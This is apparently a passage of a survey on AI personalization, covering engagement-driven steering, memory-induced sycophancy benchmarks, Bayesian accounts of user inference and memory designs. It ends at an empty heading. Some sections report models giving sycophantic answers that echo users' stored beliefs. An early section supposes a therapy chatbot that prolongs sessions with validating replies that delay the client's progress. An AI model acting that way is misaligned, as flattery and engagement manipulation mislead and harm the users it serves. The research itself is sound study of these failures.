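The left side is the user's *effective horizon*, roughly the number of interactions they look ahead. If calm music is worth 1 and the singer 0.8, the horizon must be longer than 5 interactions. If the singer is worth 0.95, it must be longer than 20. Users with shorter horizons go along with the app's objective, even though refusing would serve them better over a long enough period. This threshold applies when other people's habits make the singer the app's default and users who want calm music are too rare to easily change that default.

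A signal that takes a little effort to send lowers the threshold. Suppose the app adds a button for expressing disinterest, and pressing it takes 0.05 in effort. If the user normally listens to the singer twice as long as to calm music, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.25. The user can then keep listening to some of the singer's songs, because they can use the button to show the app what they want.

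Steering changes what a choice reveals. A far-sighted user may skip a song they love, and a short-sighted user may spend hours on something they would rather avoid. A system that treats time spent as a measure of value will misread both. Shirali's mathematical results assume that users know their own rewards and that the system knows how each type of user behaves. He also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot could prolong its conversations by giving validating replies that delay the client's progress, and a client who looked only a few replies ahead would keep accepting them.

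### When an assistant repeats what the user believes

*Sycophancy* is flattery or excessive agreement with a user, and remembering the user's opinions gives an assistant more to agree with. Suppose an assistant has stored Carla's belief that parcels often go missing, and she later asks how often they do. If it replies that losses are common, it has inferred her belief correctly but failed to serve what she values, because she doesn't want to waste $18. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this *memory-induced sycophancy* but stresses that not every use of memory is sycophantic. The assistant could use the same stored belief helpfully by explaining why the true figure is lower than she thinks.

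The best evidence from real users comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, and the students averaged 90 queries each. They gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault. The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

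| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations, in percentage points | Change with a memory profile, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Knowledge of the student can't fully explain this, since the conversations contained at least as much of it. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the content. Some models also became more sycophantic after reading synthetic conversations that contained nothing about any user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9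 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT 5.1 did not become noticeably more agreeable when given a profile. GPT-4o judged the replies, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

A second test links sycophancy more directly to inference. Two of the models each explained a policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could accurately infer the student's politics, the match was closer by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The students whose politics a model could infer may have differed in other ways, so the inference may not have caused the closer match. The closer match also isn't clearly a fault, because an assistant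 may reasonably pick a policy that fits the user's values, as long as it doesn't overstate how well the policy would work.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on neutral questions accompanied by stored memories of the user's beliefs or identity. The median model failed on 97% of the 200 test cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. These figures are a poor guide to how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because an automated search had selected combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and a model failed a case if any of its three replies was bad. A model that gave a bad reply 60% of the time, independently each time, would fail 94% of cases. Still, failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories were part of the cause.

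Models that remember well aren't necessarily better at judging when a memory should affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, 2%, on cases where it needed a memory to help the user, but it failed on 87.5% of the sycophancy cases. These tests covered only conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark for sycophancy that persists as personal agents improve themselves.

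Pulipaka and colleagues also gave the models fewer memories. When they included only memories very similar to the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When another model chose the relevant memories, sycophancy hardly changed, as we would expect if the harmful memory is often relevant. For example, Carla's opinion about lost parcels is relevant to a question about lost parcels, so a relevance filter would keep it.

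A prompt optimised automatically on sample cases struck a better compromise. It asked the model to judge the relevance of each memory and never to treat the user's beliefs or preferences as facts. On average across five models, it reduced sycophancy while preserving more of the benefit of memory than a prompt that told models to ignore memories by default.

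## Models trained on many users as learned Bayesian inference

In the examples so far, the assistant has applied Bayes' rule to a written list of user types that gives how common each type is and how it behaves. Language models instead learn to predict text from a very large number of examples, without such a list. Yet a network that learns to predict the histories of many users can make the same predictions as a Bayesian who knows the list. Researchers call this *amortized inference*, because the heavy computation happens once, during training. Each new user then needs only an ordinary pass through the network, which doesn't have to update a separate probability for every user type.

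### Why prediction leads to inference

Suppose a developer trains a network on the histories of users drawn at random from a population. A user has type z with probability P(z) and produces history h with probability P(h | z). The network never sees z. It gives each history a probability q(h), and its *log loss* is −log q(h), which is small if it gave a high probability to what actually happened. The average loss over all users is

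expected loss = −[sum over h of P(h) × log q(h)]

where P(h) = sum over z of P(z) × P(h | z)

P(h) is the probability that a random user produces history h. The expected loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from P, so the minimum is at q = P. Dividing the probability of a longer history by that of the shorter one it extends gives the network's prediction of the next message:

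q(next message | history) = sum over z of P(z | history) × P(next message | z, history)

This is the prediction of a Bayesian who considers every user type and weights each one by its posterior probability.

We can check this by counting. Suppose that half of 1,000 users want verdicts and ask for something shorter 80% of the time, while the other half ask 40% of the time. In their first message, 600 users ask, and 400 of them want verdicts. In the next message, 400 of those 600 users ask again, and 200 of the 400 who didn't ask before now do. A network that matches these frequencies predicts a request with probability 67% after an earlier request and 50% otherwise. Bayes' rule gives the same predictions. After a request, the probability that the user wants verdicts is 67%, so the probability of another request is 0.67 × 80% + 0.33 × 40% = 67%. After a message without a request, the probability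 that the user wants verdicts is 25%, so the probability of a request is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

The result depends on several conditions:

- New users come from the same population as the training users, and the assistant treats them in the same way.
- The training data link all of one user's sessions. A network that sees only separate conversations has no way to learn how one session bears on the next.
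- The network is flexible enough to represent the Bayesian prediction, and training gets close to the minimum.
- The relevant history fits into the network's input.

If these conditions hold, not knowing the user's type adds at most ln(1/P(z)) to the total log loss, however long the history. For a type that makes up 1% of users, that is about 4.6 nats. The predictions converge to those of a Bayesian who knows the type, but the belief about the type need not converge, because different types can lead to the same predictions.

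This form of the argument comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind report on networks that learn from many related tasks. Here, each user is a task. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2020) found that such training drives networks with a memory towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. In 2021, Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models. If every training document has a hidden "concept", a model has to infer the concept from the text so far to predict the next word well. *Everything Is Prediction* gives the formula, which is the one above with concepts in place of user types. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Akyürek and colleagues showed that as transformers get larger, the way they learn from examples in a prompt approaches Bayesian estimation.

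Choosing the best reply requires a policy, not just a prediction of what the user will write. A developer can train the network to learn one from the reward it earns over whole interactions with many users. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that the best such policy automatically balances exploration against exploitation. A network trained this way would learn to ask a clarifying question when the answer is worth the trouble of asking, without anyone programming the formula for the value of information.

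### The training population as the prior

The P(z) in the derivation is the share of each type in the training data, and the network uses these shares as its prior for every new user. Suppose only 1% of users want verdicts, and they ask for something shorter in 80% of exchanges, compared with 40% for other users. One such request raises the probability that a user wants a verdict from 1% to 2%. For a user who does want verdicts, the earlier rate formula gives an average of about 14 exchanges to reach even odds. It gives about 7 for a type that makes up 10% of users, and about 21 for a type that makes up 0.1%. Until then, the assistant mostly replies to these users as it would to anyone else.

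This is a consequence of being right about most people. If the network started from even odds, it would give a verdict to anyone who asked once for something shorter. Among 1,000 users, 8 of the 10 who want verdicts would get one after their first message, but so would 396 of the 990 who don't. A provider that cares about average utility should therefore keep each user type's true share in training. One that wants to limit the largest regret of any type, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, could give rare users more weight, but it would make more mistakes about common ones.

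The share of people with a given feature in the training data can also differ from the share among users. If a developer samples conversations at random, a person with fifty conversations counts fifty times as much as a person with one, so the prior describes heavy users better than occasional ones.

An exact Bayesian never infers a user type that its prior excludes. A trained network's response to a user of that type is harder to predict. Training with log loss does not constrain how the network responds to a history that no training user would produce, so the response depends on how the network generalises from its training histories. It may compromise sensibly between two familiar types of user, or treat the new user as the nearest familiar type.

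### When a model treats its own replies as evidence

A network trained on transcripts learns what both the user's messages and the replies to them reveal about the user. Learning from the replies is useful if a human adviser wrote them. An adviser who has known a client for years gives a verdict mostly to clients who want one, so a verdict is evidence that the client wants one. But the network has no such knowledge when it writes the reply itself, so its own verdict is not evidence of what the user wants.

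*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls the resulting mistake a *self-delusion*. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert. When the model has to choose, it picks each box with probability ½. It then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, because the opened box contained the prize in every record, even though the true probability is still ½.

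The same thing can happen with the job offer. Suppose one client in four wants a verdict, and the adviser gives one to 90% of those clients and 10% of the others. A model that imitates the adviser will give a new user a verdict with probability 30%. If it does, and then treats its own verdict as the adviser's, its estimate of the probability that the user wants verdicts rises from 25% to 75%, although it has received no new information about the user. It will then give another verdict with probability 70%.

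If users' reactions were uninformative, the model would eventually become certain about every user and treat a random quarter of them as wanting verdicts. It would be wrong about 37.5% of users, whereas an assistant that treated everyone as wanting the considerations would be wrong about 25%.

To avoid the mistake, the model has to treat its own reply as an *intervention*, an action that the user's type did not cause. For a reply a and a reaction o, the two updates are

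treating the reply as evidence: P(z | a, o) ∝ P(z) × P(a | z) × P(o | z, a)

treating the reply as an intervention: P(z | do(a), o) ∝ P(z) × P(o | z, a)

The symbol ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to one. The second update drops P(a | z), so the model can learn from the user's reaction to its reply but not from the reply itself. Ortega and colleagues show that a policy built on this update amounts to Thompson sampling and converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

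Whether a real assistant has this problem depends on what the people who wrote the replies in its training data knew about the user. If they knew no more than the transcript shows, P(a | z) is the same for all types and the two updates agree. The updates also agree if the observations already reveal the type. Otherwise, according to Ortega and colleagues, developers can teach a network to treat its own actions as interventions by training it with a counterfactual error signal, such as what the expert would have done in the network's place.

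### An early negative result

Even without delusions, a language model may fall short of the Bayesian prediction because its training never reached the optimum. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for this using the *martingale property*. If the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian's prediction for the next observation must equal, on average, its prediction for a later one after it samples the observations in between from its own predictions. If a model fails this test, its predictions shift on average without any new evidence. In the population of 1,000 users, the network's first prediction is 60%. If it generates the first message itself and then predicts the second, its prediction is 67% in 60% of cases and 50% in the other 40%, which again averages 60%.

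Falck and colleagues had six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, continue sequences of data from simple known sources. After 50 coin flips, most models passed the test on continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but models failed more often on continuations of 100 flips. With draws from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 failed in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty about the source fell more slowly with extra data than it would for a Bayesian.

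These results show that the models were not doing Bayesian inference about coin flips. They are weaker evidence against the derivation, which applies to the mixture a model was trained on. In web text, the order of items usually matters, and a list of random digits may turn into something else after a few lines. A perfect Bayesian predictor of web text would assign some probability to such changes, so it could fail the test too. Falck and colleagues tried to account for this by focusing on short continuations and removing outliers. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin flips.

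### Teaching a model to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025, latest version January 2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested inference about users directly. They adapted the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues so that the assistant sees only choices, not explanations. Each of the 624 simulated users has fixed preferences over departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. After every round, the researchers measured how often the assistant picked the user's favourite in 100 new sets of three flights.

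Because there are only 624 possible users, the researchers could also build an exact Bayesian assistant, which starts with equal probabilities and rules out preferences that don't fit the user's choices. The table shows some of their results. A random guess is right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
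| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |

The best language model was only as accurate after five rounds as the Bayesian assistant was after one. Asking the models to reason step by step, giving them the flights as plain numbers and extending the game to 30 rounds did not meaningfully improve their performance.

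The prior may have been part of the problem. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. This is a reasonable guess about real travellers but a bad one about simulated users, who are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. A strong prior can explain a slow start but can't easily explain why accuracy barely rises over 30 rounds, because a Bayesian with any reasonable prior would have changed its estimate by then.

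Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations, in two versions. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant in the conversations always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In *Bayesian teaching*, it recommended the flight picked by the exact Bayesian assistant, which was often the wrong one in the early rounds.

| Model | Original, round 5 | Oracle teaching, round 5 | Bayesian teaching, round 5 |
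|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A model learns more from the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, even though some are wrong, than from users' actual choices. By the derivation above, a model trained on those choices should also learn the Bayesian prediction, given enough examples. But in the first round, the user's choice depends on preferences that the conversation hasn't yet revealed, so the right answer is partly random given the model's input. The Bayesian assistant's recommendation depends only on what the conversation shows, so it is a less noisy example of how to use that evidence. This probably matters when there are only a few thousand conversations. Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations for the advantage and rejected both.

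The skill transferred to tasks that were not in the training data. Bayesian teaching on flights raised Gemma's accuracy on hotels from 37% to 66%, and its accuracy on real products in a simulated web shop from 54% to 73%. Oracle teaching raised these accuracies to 53% and 61%. Web shopping is the more interesting case because it is hard to list every possible preference, as an exact Bayesian assistant would require.

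The researchers also had 500 people state their preferences and choose flights. The original models did well after one choice, because most people want similar things, but they didn't improve with further choices. Models trained with Bayesian teaching did improve, and they were more accurate than the exact Bayesian assistant. People's choices often contradicted their stated preferences, and the exact assistant's list of possible users didn't include people like this. An assistant that rules out every preference inconsistent with a choice can discard the right one after a single careless pick.

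Qiu and colleagues studied models that are now old, and they leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would gain as much. The users in the study also had fixed tastes in flights and told the assistant the right answer after every round, which few real users do.

### What the trained models represent

A model can make the same recommendations as a Bayesian without representing any belief about the user. It might have learned shortcuts that happen to work for flights. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), including Qiu and Linzen from the original study, examined the same trained models for signs of beliefs about the user.

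In tests, the Gemma model with Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the exact assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-taught model. Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it differed from the exact assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-taught model.

To look for beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. In the middle layers of both trained models, the probes recovered an approximation to the exact belief about the user's preferences. The approximation was closer in the model trained with Bayesian teaching. In the original model, the probes recovered almost nothing.

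A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the belief. They averaged the model's internal activity over 500 examples that gave strong evidence of a certain preference, such as for cheap flights, and mixed this average into its activity during a new conversation. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should under Bayes' rule and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-taught model responded correctly 77% of the time and the oracle-taught model 52%, where chance is about 50%. Mixing in random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

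The oracle-taught model's score rose from 52% to 61% with the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs. The reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 77% to 61%. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the Bayesian-taught model's advantage. The rest may come from how each model uses a belief, or from activity copied from one network fitting less well into another.

In a final test, Tsvilodub and colleagues used a probe to read out each model's belief, then used the exact formula to choose a flight based on that belief. This raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-taught model and from 69% to 78% for the oracle-taught one. The Bayesian-taught model already uses nearly all the information the probes can find, so most of its remaining errors come from imprecise beliefs. The oracle-taught model has information about the user that its recommendations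 don't reflect.

This resembles the finding of Tsaknakis and colleagues that assistants often discover a preference and then fail to use it. One remedy is to have the model write down its estimate of the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues found that asking a model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculating the best flight from those ratings, usually worked better than asking the model for a recommendation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model to write down its estimates. In the paper's film task, the model learns to estimate the user's eight preference weights and the resulting utility of every candidate film, then recommends the film with the highest utility.

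The model also seems to recompute its belief from the whole conversation. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted the model's information flow so that it could only pass a running belief from one round to the next, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When it could only gather evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. Neither restriction matches what the model normally does, but the second is closer.

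### Giving each user a vector

Other methods represent the user explicitly, as a short list of numbers called a *user vector*. The reward of reply a to prompt x for user i is then

reward = sum over features j of λ(i, j) × φ(j, x, a)

where φ(j, x, a) measures how much of feature j the reply has, and λ(i, j) is the weight that user i gives to it. The features might correspond to brevity or frankness, but the network learns them from data and they need not have names. All users share the same features, so the system has to learn only a few weights for each new user.

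Variational preference learning (Poddar and colleagues, 2024) was an early method of this family for language models. It trains one network to turn a user's past comparisons into a probability distribution over the user vector, and another to score replies given that vector. The first network performs amortized inference, and the distribution it outputs is an explicit belief about the user. Simpler versions followed in 2025 (Shenfeld and colleagues; Bose and colleagues), in which a user's reward is a weighted sum of shared components, as in the formula.

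A user vector has some advantages over inference from raw text. It can describe a user unlike anyone in the training data, as long as the user differs only in how much weight they give to features the network has learned. If some training users care mostly about brevity and others mostly about frankness, the system can represent a newcomer who cares about both. And if the system infers the vector only from the user's choices, it can't treat its own replies as evidence about the user. But the vector can't represent a feature that the shared network never learned, and it doesn't capture the many things users reveal in words.

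Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when a system can learn the shared features quickly. Suppose every user in the data gives brevity twice as much weight as frankness. Their comparisons then reveal only the total, 2 × brevity + frankness, and the system can't tell how much each feature contributes to it. The total is enough to choose replies for these users, but the system needs to know the features separately to serve a new user with the opposite weights. Kang's condition, *decision-relevant user diversity*, requires that the users' weights vary enough to reveal any error in the shared features that would change somebody's best reply. It holds if the weight vectors span the feature space.

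Kang proves that with enough diversity, the total expected regret of a simple greedy learner stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Without that diversity, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. This greedy learner doesn't get stuck like the ones in the pricing examples, because it shows users randomly sampled replies and keeps receiving comparisons between them. The regret counts only the reply the learner ranks highest in each round, so it excludes any loss from the other replies users see.

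The lower bound is less secure than the upper one. Both theorems assume that the set of candidate models is compact (roughly, that it has no gaps at its edges) and that in each model every user's best reply beats the alternatives by a fixed margin. Diversity fails only if some candidates recommend different replies yet predict almost identical choices. The two assumptions appear to rule this out, because candidates with clear and different favourites must also predict noticeably different choices. Kang's theorem for learning from a fixed dataset supports this, since it gives a fast rate under the same two assumptions without requiring diversity. If they do rule it out, diversity affects how high the fixed limit is, and logarithmic growth would need a weaker assumption, such as letting the margin shrink towards zero.

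These methods have had mixed results in practice. Kang notes that some studies report gains from personalised reward models, while Rezk and colleagues found in 2025 that models without personalisation often do as well or better, both at predicting rewards and in the quality of the final replies. Kang suggests that user diversity may explain the conflict. In Kang's main simulation, ten users with varied weights answered 400,000 comparisons in total, and regret levelled off within the first half, which is still thousands of comparisons per user. The simulation didn't include a population without diversity, so it doesn't test whether a lack of diversity explains the poor results on real data.

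## What stored memory keeps of a history

A network that reads a user's whole history can approach the Bayesian prediction, but most assistants read a stored memory instead. A system writes that memory from the history, often long before the user asks the current question.

*Mutual information*, I(z; h), measures how much the history h reduces uncertainty about the user's type z, on average. If a system writes the memory m from the history alone, then

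I(z; m) = I(z; h) − I(z; h | m) ≤ I(z; h)

The subtracted term is the information about the user that the history would still add for a reader who already had the memory. It is never negative, so a memory can't carry more of this information than the history did, a standard result called the *data-processing inequality*. The memory carries as much as the history only if it is a sufficient statistic, as an exact belief state is. Total variation distance obeys the same rule, so the lower bound on regret is at least as high for an assistant that reads the memory as for one that reads the history, and a more capable model can't recover what the memory left out.

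The inequality does not account for how easy the information is to use. A one-line note can lead to better replies than a hundred conversations if the model would have missed the evidence in them.

### What one note leaves out

Suppose a memory entry reads "prefers short answers". It might describe a user who asked for something shorter after 8 of 10 replies, or one who did so after 80 of 100. If every possible request rate is equally likely at the start, the probability of a request after the next reply is (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of requests and n the number of replies. This gives 75% for the first user and 79% for the second, so for now the assistant can treat them alike. If each user then accepts ten long replies, the estimates fall to 41% and 72%. The assistant should reconsider giving short answers to the first user and keep giving them to the second, but it can't tell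 from the memory entry which user it has.

The note also omits the setting. Suppose the user with 100 replies read 80 of them on a phone and made all 80 requests there. The user made no requests after the 20 replies read at a computer, so the estimate for that setting is 1 in 22, or about 5%. The missing date matters too, because the requests may all come from one busy month two years ago.

A single line of memory could record all of this: "asked for something shorter after 80 of 80 replies on a phone and 0 of 20 on a computer, March to May 2026". But the system could write that line only if it had already identified the device as relevant.

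A note can lose information that doesn't matter for one decision but does for another. In the earlier case, users who want verdicts ask for something shorter 80% of the time and other users 40%. Suppose the system writes the note after seven or more requests in ten replies. The note separates the two types as well as the ten messages did, with a total variation distance of 0.82, so an assistant that starts from even odds and only has to choose between a verdict and the considerations does as well with the note as with the messages. But if the user made exactly seven requests, the messages imply an 83% probability that the user wants verdicts, while the note implies 94%. In the earlier example, a clarifying question is worth the burden at 83% but not at 94%, so an assistant relying on the note skips a question it should have asked.

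*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) develops this idea into a theory in which a memory of limited size is judged by the loss it causes in later decisions. Providers would find this theory hard to apply because they can't foresee most of those decisions.

### Six designs

Every design has to write something down, bring it back at the right time and let it affect the reply.

| Design | Writing | Retrieving | Using | Main loss |
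|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Store every message | Put everything in the prompt | The model infers the preference from raw text | None, while the history fits, but the model may overlook the evidence |
| Retrieved passages | Store every message | Search for passages that resemble the request | The model infers it from a few passages | Evidence that doesn't resemble the request |
| Written notes | A model extracts separate facts | Search the notes, or include them all | The model reads stated facts | Counts, settings and exceptions |
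| Profile | A model keeps rewriting one summary | Include it in every prompt | The model reads a general description | Details that seemed unimportant |
| Learned vector | Training or a formula turns feedback into numbers | Load this user's numbers | They alter the model's input or internal activity | Whatever the numbers can't express |
| Changed weights | Train the model on the user's data | Load this user's version | The model replies as usual | The date and source of each fact |

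ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly combine designs that store text. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a learned vector. Each known user's vector is a shared vector plus a personal offset, and the system learns both from comparisons while it trains the language model. A new user gets only the shared vector, so the replies are ones that suit people in general.

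Fine-tuning a model may suit users better than adding text to its prompt. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred replies from models fine-tuned on user preference data to replies from models given user information in the prompt. But users can read and correct a stored note, which they can't do with a model's weights.

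### Remembering facts and following preferences

Memory benchmarks test different abilities. LongMemEval consists of questions about a long chat history, and a question usually identifies the fact needed to answer it. In PrefEval, the user reveals a preference and, after unrelated dialogue, makes a request that doesn't mention the preference but should be answered in light of it. PERMA tests whether an assistant can choose suitable replies and complete tasks for a user with a long history. PersonaMem, as *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes it, tests whether an assistant can follow a changing user profile across sessions and pick the reply that fits.

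*Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) compares several designs on three of these benchmarks. Its own system, also called Leto, keeps every conversation, extracts facts linked to the original messages, and writes a short profile that goes into every prompt. Mem0 and Hindsight are existing systems that extract facts. The table gives accuracy and the average amount of stored text per LongMemEval question, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

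| Memory | LongMemEval | Tokens per question | PrefEval | PERMA, choice of reply across several domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 0 | 1.4% | 56.7% |
| Full history | 51.6% | 111,569 | 3.3% | 71.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 66.4% | 9,813 | 13.1% | 68.2% |
| Mem0 | 69.2% | 1,113 | 33.5% | 67.5% |
| Hindsight | 70.0% | 701 | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Leto | 73.2% | 1,185 | 60.5% | 72.0% |

Searching for similar passages works fairly well when the question names the information needed, but much less well on PrefEval. Chen and Paracha illustrate the problem with a wheelchair user who asks for a hotel. The request doesn't mention the wheelchair, so a search for similar text can miss the fact that determines whether the user can stay at a given hotel. Including the user's profile in every prompt avoids this problem.

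GPT-4o mini followed the user's preference in only 3.3% of PrefEval cases, even though the full history contained the preference every time. This is the clearest evidence that keeping information isn't enough, but GPT-4o mini is an old, small model. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, another small model, followed the preference in 68.8% of PrefEval cases without any memory system. Differences in prompts, dialogue length and judging probably explain much of this gap, so PrefEval scores from different papers aren't comparable.

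Chen and Paracha define the utility of a memory as the difference it makes:

U(x, m) = y(x, m) − y(x, no memory)

where y is 1 if the assistant succeeds at request x and 0 if it fails. The utility can be negative. On PERMA's tasks across several domains, a system called Letta had the highest score for how well its memory matched the user's true preferences. Yet the assistant completed 54.8% of tasks with Letta and 60.5% with no memory at all. Letta's memory turned failure into success in 11.5% of tasks and success into failure in 17.2%.

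### Failures to recall, to infer and to apply

A wrong reply can come from any stage, and each needs a different remedy. Sometimes evidence is stored but can't be retrieved. On LoCoMo, another test of long conversations, Chen and Paracha looked at simple questions that passage retrieval answered correctly and Leto didn't. In about 40% of them, the evidence included a message that Leto had kept but couldn't find, because none of its extracted facts pointed to that message.

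Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, studied preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. Four simulated users each had 99 sessions over four simulated months and revealed their preferences only by reacting to the assistant. The assistant then had to pick the right setting for each of 14 preferences, at work and in personal life. The figures are averages over four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

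| What the assistant received | Correct setting |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Raw messages, searched | 49.9% |
| Mem0's notes, searched | 50.0% |
| MemOS's memories, searched | 50.0% |
| A file of notes, included in full | 59.2% |

When the researchers told the models the right setting, every model picked it at least 96% of the time for every user, so the difficulty was getting the preference to the model. An applicable preference appeared in only 7 of 334 inputs from the three searched memories, compared with 60 of 111 inputs from the file. In two cases that Li and colleagues traced, all three systems had stored the preference but failed to retrieve it. The same model wrote the notes for Mem0 and the file, which suggests that much of the difference came from searching. A search can miss an objection to an unwanted reminder, for example, because the objection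 doesn't resemble the next task for which a reminder would be unwelcome.

A model can also receive all the evidence and fail to infer what it implies. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, tests this inference separately. In its synthetic tests, any candidate reply can be the right one, depending on the feedback history in the prompt, so a model can't do well by picking the most generally popular reply. Models without special training struggled both to predict which reply the user would prefer and to write one. Fine-tuning was "almost necessary", and it improved models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The HorizonBench results on changed preferences suggest that newer models still find such inference difficult. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use synthetic preferences to train a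 model to infer a user's reward function from a few labelled preferences, and report that it also personalises to real users.

The remaining failures happen even though the model receives the preference in plain words. Chen and Paracha counted a preference as present if at least 40% of its main words appeared in the text supplied to the model. With Leto, the preference was present in 84% of PrefEval cases, and the model followed it in 64% of those. About 30 of the 39.5 percentage points that Leto lost therefore came from cases where the preference was present. The word-matching test is rough, since the model also followed about 42% of the preferences that the test missed, presumably because Leto had paraphrased many of them.

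Some preferences, such as wanting a verdict without reasons, conflict with a model's habits, and better memory alone would not make the model follow them reliably. In tests by Li and colleagues, the five hardest settings included terse replies, hidden reasoning and few alternatives. Telling the models the right setting raised correct selections of these five from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that followed them rose only from 24% to 59%. One model chose to hide its reasoning but still added a section with three reasons for its answer.

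### Turning corrections into a vector

One way round the problem of describing a preference in words is to skip the description. A user may never write "I like to see every step" but keep asking for missing steps. UPSHIFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, computes a vector from such corrections while leaving the model's weights unchanged:

user vector = average over sessions of (activity in a later reply − activity in the first reply)

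activity in a new reply = usual activity + α × user vector

"Activity" means the numbers inside the network at one layer, and α sets the strength of the change. The later reply is the one given after the user's feedback. Averaging should mostly cancel changes specific to one topic and keep a correction the user makes in every session.

Wang and colleagues tested the full method on 40 simulated users, each with 60 past conversations. Another language model, given the user's profile, compared replies on ten new topics per user. The results are Elo ratings, and the best version of the method raised Qwen3-8B's from 1364 to 1605 and Qwen3-32B's from 1342 to 1592. By the usual Elo formula, Qwen3-8B's gain of 241 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

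Less of the gain was personal than these figures suggest. A user's own vector beat other users' vectors by only 32 to 105 points, a win rate of about 55% to 65%, and Wang and colleagues tested this for only five users. Much of the improvement probably comes from what most people's corrections have in common. The users were also built from LinkedIn profiles, which contain no preferences about replies, so the judge had to guess from each person's career which replies they would like.

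Averaging loses some of the same information as the note about short answers. If a user asks for shorter replies on a phone and longer ones at a computer, the two corrections partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one vector can't switch between conflicting preferences depending on the task. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, and a provider may have to recompute every user's vector when it updates the model.

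### Facts applied where they don't belong

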